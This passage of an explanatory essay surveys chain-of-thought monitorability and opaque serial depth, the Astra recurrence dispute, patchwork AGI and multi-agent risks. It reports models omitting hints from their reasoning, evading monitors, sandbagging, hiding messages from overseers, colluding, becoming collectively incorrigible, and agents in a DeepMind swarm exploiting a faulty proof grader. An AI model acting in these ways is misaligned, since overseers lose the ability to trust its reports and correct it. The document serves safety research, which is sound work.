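| Continuous latent chain of thought | Up, then back to the bottom | L × T | 600,000 |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | Into later conversations | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The table leaves out the logarithmic factors, which reflect the work inside each step. It shows what a design permits, but a trained model may use much less.

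Some recurrent designs are less worrying than the table suggests. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that has developed its own version of the measure, points out that Mamba, a well-known recurrent model, has a mathematically equivalent form that computes many steps in parallel. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable Transformer, regardless of how it is run.

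These results also support the premise that developers have a choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, meaning the reasoning can be as long as necessary provided it keeps passing through readable text. The industry has largely worked this way so far, getting longer reasoning by letting models write more. According to Redwood Research, the depth of open-source models hasn't grown much in recent years, and none that uses a chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's version of the measure.

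However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that readability has no precise definition. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or considering what purpose the text served in training. Text that a model learned by imitating human writing probably means what it appears to mean, but heavy training for other goals weakens this argument. Under Redwood Research's more permissive rule, text counts as readable if the model learned its tokens from human-readable material and developers haven't changed the system to use those tokens as a code for something else. This rule is easy to apply, but a chain of thought that has degenerated into gibberish during training would still count as readable.

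### When the text leaves out what mattered

In April 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that seems to undermine the whole approach. Its researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. The Japanese version of the Naru News article, *AIの「考え中」の文* (科学なるほど新聞, 2026), gives a figure of 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

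Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief. The reasoning often went through the options one by one as though working towards the answer, which would have given a reader a false idea of why Claude chose that answer.

Google DeepMind researchers reply that taking a hint requires almost no reasoning. A model can copy an answer from the question within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write down that it did so. The depth argument applies only to long computations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests by Emmons and colleagues (2025) and by Deng and colleagues (2025), who chose tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, then looked for ways to make the models succeed without the monitor noticing. The models struggled to do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues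 expect that a model that was capable enough, or trained to evade the monitor, would eventually succeed.

This reply seems right about the hint experiment, but it means that the chain of thought can't be relied on as a full account of why a model gave an answer. It is better evidence about long plans, which would probably cause the worst harms. The reply also depends on models being unable to do much without writing out their reasoning, and that can change.

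Researchers can also test readability directly instead of inferring it from a model's design. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a monitor read the reasoning and judge whether testers had altered the prompt, which steps led to a correct answer, or whether the response has a property such as harmfulness. They score the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of the first and 80% of the second scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it leaves no case unflagged.

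Developers need both these tests and measurements of depth. The tests come closer to measuring what overseers care about, but they require a finished model, and their results depend on which tasks the testers choose. Depth can be measured earlier and is harder to dispute, but it doesn't reflect the effects of training.

### The dispute over Astra

The danger that Shah and Dragan's essay describes became a public controversy two weeks before the essay appeared. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. The report's anonymous source had knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer, runs some or all of its layers several times before it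 writes the next token.

The technique is attractive because it needs less computing power for each prompt, and many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). The drawback is that part of the reasoning never appears in natural language.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI was about to cross a red line. He said OpenAI had admitted that better monitoring might have prevented an incident earlier that year, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hashim reports that some critics objected to any loss of monitorability for the sake of performance because they wanted a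 norm that no company would ever make that trade.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

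How reassuring is a factor of two? Redwood Research gives a formula for the approximate depth of a standard Transformer:

layers × (4 log₂ of the hidden dimension + log₂ of the text length + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The hidden dimension is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With 60 layers, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the result is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice doubles this to 10,320. A thousand steps of latent reasoning would bring it to more than five million. On Pachocki's figure, Astra is nowhere near that. However, Redwood Research estimates that even a doubling equals years of growth at the usual pace, and outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published the design of either model.

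OpenAI released the model on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

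In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that inference. A harmful task may require a lot of written reasoning without requiring the model to write anything harmful, because ordinary working notes are useful for harmful projects too. This is a gap in the depth argument, which shows that long computations leave a trace in the text, whereas a bad motive may take very little computation. Mowshowitz also notes that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good alignment comes from reading its chain of thought, the method that had become less reliable.

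### What caused the decline?

Korbak, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or training pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains all of it, because the drop was well out of line with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes without any written reasoning. Mowshowitz would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute cautioned that it had little time for testing and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

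In November, OpenAI researchers published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps, and that some architectural changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

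This finding casts doubt on the view that reasoning will stay readable if developers choose the right architecture. Depth limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down, but not how much it can do in each step. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single forward pass, which leaves the measured depth unchanged. If better training is the main cause, limiting depth would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not prevent it.

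The loss may not be inevitable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", but he hopes to reverse some of the decline. One cause he mentions is that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Separating the two better might help. Pachocki also wants to train monitors with direct access to a network's internal state. Still, Shah and Dragan seem right to say "strive", because declining to build recurrent models probably won't be enough.

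### A limit on depth, or a duty to show that monitoring works

A limit on opaque serial depth would fit this position. So would a rule that allowed deeper models if the developer could show that people can monitor them as effectively as more transparent ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures, which is close to a limit, but they don't propose a number.

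A limit would be fairly easy to apply, since a developer could calculate a model's depth before training it. But it would sometimes restrict the wrong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth under Redwood Research's definition only because it does some very long sequences of very small calculations, and Redwood Research regards counting these as high depth as a flaw in the definition. A limit could also be too lenient on text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. Some of them count as shallow because every draft consists of ordinary tokens, but Redwood Research suspects that their reasoning would be much less legible than a normal chain of thought. A limit would also forbid an efficient technique, so a company that adopted the limit when its competitors didn't would be at a disadvantage.

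A duty to show that monitoring works would address the actual concern and allow new designs that turn out to be safe. But the developer would need tests good enough to show this. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in a test and trying to hide it. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. On this evidence, a limit seems the safer rule for now, though cruder, because it doesn't rely on the tested model's cooperation.

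Either rule would need information that companies don't currently publish. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what they should disclose:

- **Depth.** Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They could express it as a multiple of the depth of some openly available model.
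- **Evidence.** They would publish what they know about how well people can monitor these models. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and report to the public, perhaps every six months.
- **Policy.** They would explain which designs they consider risky, what evidence would persuade them that such a design is acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

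The outside experts might not need to see a model's design. Redwood Research thinks that interviews with employees, along with a way for staff to report false statements, could be enough to verify the model's depth. The proposal covers prototypes partly because it is cheaper for a company to abandon a design early. It would reveal some intellectual property, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies this. It wouldn't stop anyone from building an opaque model, but someone outside OpenAI would have checked Pachocki's "factor of two" claim.

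Others already support parts of this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on grounds of accountability that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. A binding limit would also need a body to enforce it, such as the one Hassabis proposes.

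Redwood Research also asks companies to disclose how their agents communicate. Agents that exchange messages in ordinary text add nothing to the measured depth, however many of them there are, because someone could read every message. Agents could instead pass each other their internal states, which may be faster, but nobody can read those states. Some ways of doing this would barely change the measured depth, so a group of agents could become much harder to monitor while each model stayed within the limit.

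## Could AGI arrive as a network of agents instead of a single system?

Most safety tests, like limits on hidden reasoning, apply to one model at a time. Bratton and colleagues suggest in their institute essay that AGI may be a network of agents, tools, institutions and people rather than a single model. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky presented an earlier, related idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explained intelligence as the joint product of many small processes that cannot think on their own (Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*).

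### The argument from evolution

Bratton and colleagues regard the major transitions in the history of life, from the first multicellular bodies to human culture, as highly social, and they expect the next jump in intelligence to be social too. The word "symbiotic" probably reflects Agüera y Arcas's earlier work. According to Harvard's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), his book on intelligence draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that different organisms merged into more complex ones and that these mergers played a key role in the evolution of cells.

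Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay, had already made the case with the sociologist James Evans in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper argues that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit rather than upgrading the individual brain. Language let people build on knowledge they could not have worked out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.

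The history supports this less clearly than they suggest. They cite Robin Dunbar's research on primates, which links intelligence to the size of social groups. But Dunbar hypothesized that species with larger groups also evolved larger brains, so the individual animals improved too.

The analogy also raises the problem of cheating. Groups of cells became single organisms without cheating cells undermining them, and *Evolution of Multicellularity* (Veit, 2026) describes how this happened as one of the last puzzles in evolution. The cells of a body have a common interest because they mostly share the same genes, whereas agents that belong to rival companies lack one. The analogy makes an intelligent network conceivable, but it doesn't show that such a network would hold together.

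### An agent as an assembly

The essay next argues that each of today's agents "appears singular, but is a multitude", meaning that it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. The governance adviser Mark Neely quotes the passage in *Agent networks* (2026). A coding agent, for example, might use an expensive model to plan, a cheaper one to edit files and a text file to keep notes. If its owner replaced both models, the agent would carry on from the same notes under the same rules.

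Bratton and colleagues conclude that the intelligence of a network will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", the software that connects the network's parts. They add that a well-coordinated network can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. In *Science*, Evans and colleagues compare such a network to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them.

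Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that a single model can also reason like a group. In their experiments with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the chain of thought often resembled a debate between several points of view. Prompting the models to reason this way, and amplifying the tendency, improved their accuracy on hard problems. The tendency grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

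### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had used economic arguments to reach a similar conclusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* sets out their patchwork AGI hypothesis that general capability may first arise from many specialised agents working together. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform.

Tomašev and colleagues begin their argument with price. A frontier model can do many things, but for most tasks a cheaper model is good enough. Suppose processing an invoice costs $2 with a frontier model and 5 cents with a specialised agent. A company with 100 invoices could send 95 routine ones to the specialist and 5 unusual ones to the frontier model, and pay about $15 instead of $200. They expect specialists to keep a small price advantage even if frontier models become much cheaper. Demand would then produce many narrow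 agents, and software to route work among them.

Delegation could join these agents into something more general. In the paper's example, a client wants a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code on the figures to look for trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

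None of the four agents could have written the report alone. In a market, an agent could buy a skill it lacked from another agent it had never worked with, so the network might not need a central orchestrator. The network could also hire people for narrow or physical jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

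How soon this might happen depends partly on how much work it takes to connect agents. If every connection needs custom engineering, the network will stay sparse. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools and data, reduce that work and could let the network grow very quickly.

The hypothesis has precedents. Tomašev and colleagues credit Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services than from one agent. In the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025), Google DeepMind scientist Bullard modelled how systems with different skills might form coalitions. Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025) cites groups of AI agents that trade, manage logistics and control traffic signals. But each group does one kind of job, so they are evidence of collective skill and not of general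 intelligence.

### What controlled comparisons found

Many comparisons of teams of agents with single agents are unfair because the team gets more computing power. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to correct for this by giving every system the same tools and the same total number of iterations, so each member of a team had fewer iterations than an agent working alone. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

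They tested four designs. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The table shows average scores on four sets of tasks, with percentage changes relative to the single agent.

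| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Teams mostly did slightly worse than single agents on two sets of programming and system administration tasks, but each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

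The financial result supports Bratton and colleagues' claim about rules and procedures, since the same models with the same tools scored 34.9% alone and 63.1% under an orchestrator. But the planning scores show that procedures can also make models perform worse. Better models generally scored higher under every design, so orchestration seems to amplify or reduce the ability the models already have.

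Coordination also added overhead relative to a single agent, by 58% in independent teams, 285% in centralised ones and 515% in hybrids. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is a rule of thumb at best, because decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45%. The researchers' statistical model also explained only about 37% of the variation in results. It was better at predicting which design would work best, and did so correctly in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

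These experiments don't really test patchwork AGI, because each team in the main comparison consisted of copies of one model and the single agent had all the team's tools. The gain in finance therefore didn't come from pooling different specialists' skills. A fair test would compare a mixed group of cheap specialists with one frontier model at the same total cost.

The tests also leave out the user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that researchers have so far derived their scaling principles without a user, and that for agents serving users "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design".

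### Problems that split and problems that don't

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to see why the finance and planning results differed so much. In one finance task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company filings, then followed further leads one after another, and ran out of turns before it had covered enough of the topic. A centralised team could research several aspects of the merger at once. The searches hardly depended on one another, and the orchestrator needed only their findings.

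One planning task, set in Minecraft, was to craft a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe (six blocks in a two-by-three pattern), move the blocks into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task that couldn't be usefully divided.

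*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a graph of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a task has 13 steps that take an hour each. If 12 are independent and the last combines their results, 12 agents can finish in two hours. If each step depends on the one before it, any number of agents will take 13 hours, plus any time they spend messaging each other.

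Splitting a task among agents also loses information, because each agent knows only what the others pass on about their work, whereas a single agent can consult everything it has done so far. This loss matters less when a program can check each part separately.

In tests of *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, a team of agents divided each proof into subgoals. Giving the team more model calls worked better than starting a new team from scratch, up to a budget of about 1,200 calls. For an agent working step by step, starting over became better after about 22 calls.

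Adding more copies doesn't help indefinitely. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell as the team grew, most sharply on reasoning tasks. Teams of small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, only got worse as they grew. All these models are old by now, so the reasons for the gains and losses will probably stay true longer than the exact numbers.

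### Speed at a price

The philosopher Toby Ord treats a swarm, a large group of agents working in parallel, as another way to spend computing power on a problem. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens for one agent. In symbols, n agents with t tokens each perform like one agent with

n^λ × t tokens,

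where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.5, four agents with t tokens each match one agent with 2t. The swarm uses 4t tokens in total, twice as many, but can finish in half the time.

By this formula, a million agents would match one agent with roughly 1,000 to 16,000 times the tokens, though this is a very long extrapolation. Naam doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). But Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, and he thinks swarms could make a runaway process of AI improving AI more likely.

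### Would one strong model absorb the network?

A sceptic can accept all these gains and still expect AGI to be a single system. On this view, a network makes up for weaknesses that better models won't have. Tomašev and colleagues say a network can get round a model's limited memory for text, narrow training data and lack of tools, but developers are working on all of these. In December 2025, they noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours, but models can now handle much longer ones. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the advantage of teams of agents shrank as the underlying models improved.

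The debates that Evans and colleagues found inside reasoning models also fit the sceptic's view, because they show one model learning to do the work of a group. Evans and colleagues take the same debates as proof that intelligence is social.

However, a better model cannot replace every other agent. A bank's agent can use customer records that no other company may see, and an agent with permission to sign contracts doesn't lose its role because a rival's model reasons better. This kind of dispersed knowledge is part of Tomašev and colleagues' economic case. It is a good reason to expect networks of agents to last, but not to expect general intelligence to appear in them first.

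On present evidence, AGI seems more likely to arrive as a single general model than as a network, though networks would then determine much of what it does. Two other institute essays are consistent with this view. Genewein lists better coordination among agents as a route from AGI to superintelligence, so it matters most after AGI exists. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on thresholds in coordination as well as the skills of individual AIs.

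### Do many copies count as many minds?

If a thousand agents all run on one model, it isn't obvious whether they form a network or a single system. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev (2026) thinks it is far from clear whether an agent's "self" lies in its model, its software or its history, and complains that few people are running experiments on this. Ananthaswamy describes a mathematical result from researchers in Canada and Germany, who showed that a group of simple agents following simple rules can be equivalent to one larger agent acting in several environments at once.

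Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, would reject the question of whether AGI will be one system or many, because he and Cosma Shalizi see AI as a condensed form of human culture, not as an individual intelligence in the making.

For safety, it matters more whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same flaw one time in a thousand, but if they are copies that fail on the same inputs, this will happen one time in ten. Starting a copy with a fresh context helps somewhat. datawitch (2026), in *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?*, recommends having code reviewed by an agent that hasn't seen the author's reasoning, preferably one from a different family of models.

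Similarity has advantages too. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting goals, which makes them easier to coordinate. But if the shared goal is bad, their similarity removes a check on it.

### What follows for safety

If AGI arrives as a single system, its developer can test it before release, study its goals and add safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework suits this case. People would still have to manage how copies of the system interact, but they would know which system to examine.

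A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide enough range of subjects. The change could come gradually, or suddenly when someone releases orchestration software that makes better use of existing agents. A sudden change would challenge the assumption of approximate continuity in Google DeepMind's safety plan, because capabilities could rise sharply without a new model or a large increase in computing power. The rise could therefore happen without prompting a new round of tests.

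*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that making models well behaved one at a time is not enough. Evans and colleagues go further and warn that focusing on one giant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, since single models keep improving and a network of powerful models would inherit their flaws. Tomašev and colleagues more sensibly want safeguards for groups as well as for each agent.

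Testing only single models is the worse error, because it risks missing AGI altogether if AGI arrives as a network of agents. If AGI turns out to be a single system, testing groups will have wasted some money, though it may still catch ordinary failures between agents. But no developer can test every group of agents its customers might build. Neely proposes holding someone responsible for the orchestration, since a regulator may be unable to inspect a group that keeps changing but can still ask who designed it, what it has permission to do and who answers for the results.

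## What goes wrong when many AI agents interact?

A group of AI agents can fail even if every member would pass its own safety tests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, whose 44 authors include several from Google DeepMind. It names three failures:

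- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

### Miscoordination

Suppose two self-driving cars have to let an ambulance through, which can pass only if both pull over to the same side. In each cell of the table, the first number is car A's payoff and the second is car B's.

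| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side of the road is better, so a car can't work out alone which to choose. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model followed its own rule correctly. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

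Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but it may persist where agents have no time to communicate, such as when driving in traffic.

### Conflict

Suppose two companies each use an agent to manage a fishing fleet on the same lake. Each agent can limit its catch so that the fish recover, or it can overfish.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
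|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A overfishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each earn one more by overfishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore overfish and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each. Both agents are aligned with their owners, and the result is bad because each serves its owner so faithfully.

Economists call this a social dilemma, and language models don't reliably overcome it. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models date from 2024 or before, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains when models improve.

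DeepMind had studied such dilemmas long before agents ran on language models. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error in small video games. In one, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that briefly knocked the other out of the game. They fired more when apples were scarce. In these games, unlike in the table above, each agent could react to what the other had just done, so one agent's selfish move could set off retaliation. Later work at DeepMind found that agents cooperated better if they were also averse to unequal rewards.

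Agents that train together can get used to one another's habits, so good results within the group may not carry over to agents they haven't trained with. Melting Pot, a set of test games that DeepMind released in 2021, tested for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Four years later, Hammond and colleagues complained that developers still test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will meet others in use. They also noted that methods for getting simple game-playing agents to reward one another's cooperation had not yet transferred to language models.

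### Collusion

The fishing table also describes two shops if "holds back" is changed to "keeps prices high" and "overfishes" to "undercuts". The shops do best together, at 3 each, when both keep prices high, but their customers, who don't appear in the table, pay those prices. People therefore want the fishing agents to reach the top left cell and the shops' agents to stay out of it.

Pricing agents can collude without communicating, because they compete every day. If two agents both keep their prices high, each earns 3 a day. An agent that undercuts its rival earns 4 on the first day, but if the rival then cuts its own price, both earn 2 a day from then on. After a week, the undercutter has earned 4 + 6 × 2 = 16, instead of the 21 it would have earned if both had kept their prices high. An agent that learns from experience can discover this by itself, even if its developer never thought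 about collusion.

Something like this seems to have happened at German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Although that software was much simpler than a language model, the stations' margins rose by 9% in markets with some competition and by 28% in those with just two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite.

Agents might also collude in secret by hiding messages in ordinary text. Another study in the report tested whether one model could write innocent-looking text containing a message that a second model could read but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%, though neither was trained to do this. This is a problem for safety methods such as amplified oversight, which depend on one model exposing another's faults.

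Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI becomes more capable, because the agents' own incentives favour these outcomes.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of agents can behave in ways that have no obvious source in any single agent. Andrea Baronchelli and two colleagues showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), using a game much like the one with the ambulance. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name from the same list. Agents gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group.

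The groups, which had between 24 and 200 members, still settled on a single name. Agents that meet often enough can therefore sometimes resolve miscoordination on their own. But the groups also favoured some names over others, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference between them. A slight preference that appears only after an agent has played a few rounds can grow as its partners adapt to it, so a developer who tested one fresh copy of the model would not detect the bias.

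The researchers also added a minority of agents that always stuck to a different name. Once this minority was large enough, the whole group switched to that name. This effect is useful if a convention needs correcting, but it also gives an attacker a way to change the behaviour of agents it doesn't control.

The experiments show that a group can have a bias that none of its members has. The choice of a name is harmless, though, and the experiments don't show that groups would drift towards harmful conventions as easily.

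### Why good members can make a bad group

William Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a general reason for these results in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*: many safety properties don't carry over from the members of a group to the whole. His examples concern refusals and human control.

A model may refuse a harmful request but accept each of its parts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. The hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. Each copy received only its own task, so none had a clear reason to refuse. Anthropic's monitoring initially failed for much the same reason.

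Humans can also lose control of a group of agents. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are individually corrigible, meaning they let people correct them or switch them off, can become incorrigible together once each has to take the others' behaviour into account. For example, two trading agents that would each pause for human approval when working alone might not do so if whichever one paused would lose the trade to the other.

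These results show only that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, so tests of single agents can't guarantee that a group will be safe. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments with actual groups.

### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

Google DeepMind ran one such experiment to see how a swarm collaborates, not to test whether it would cheat, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which appeared on 3 September 2026, tbreak reports. Judging by its title, the institute's essay *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* is about the same experiment.

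The researchers simulated a mathematics conference with 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent played a mathematician with a particular speciality. Together they had to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Some of the conjectures were simple and some were famous open questions.

The agents had instructions to cooperate. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions also forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get round the checks would be detected and earn "zero credit", but only the grader enforced this rule.

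According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw that made the grader accept submissions that didn't prove the original conjecture. The trick reached other agents through the library and later through messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

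The researchers sorted the agents by how they had responded:

| Role | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it under competitive pressure |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Never found out about the flaw |

Across the whole swarm, 14% of agents cheated, but most agents didn't know about the flaw and so couldn't choose to use it. Of the 38 that knew, 14 used it, or 37%. Those 14 were enough to ruin the result for everyone, because a single false proof could close a problem.

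The converts reasoned as in the fishing table. A problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so an honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and then lose the problem to a one-line fake. Some agents saw fake proofs enter the library without penalty and correctly concluded that the warning had been a bluff.

### Why the protest failed

The whistleblowers refused to cheat and actively opposed the cheating. Prover-beta filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving things until integrity was restored. Prover-rho told the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Prover-phi called for the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Others audited suspicious proofs or proposed repairs to the grader.

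None of this stopped the cheating, because the whistleblowers couldn't withdraw a proof, suspend another agent or change the grader, which went on accepting fakes. They could only reach someone with those powers through a private feedback tool, which nobody was actively monitoring. Le Fil IA's *DeepMind teste 100 agents IA dans une simulation* (2026), a French summary of a report in The Decoder, also attributes the failure to the lack of any way to enforce the rules. Events also moved so fast that even a person who checked the complaints once an hour could have arrived after the last problem was gone.

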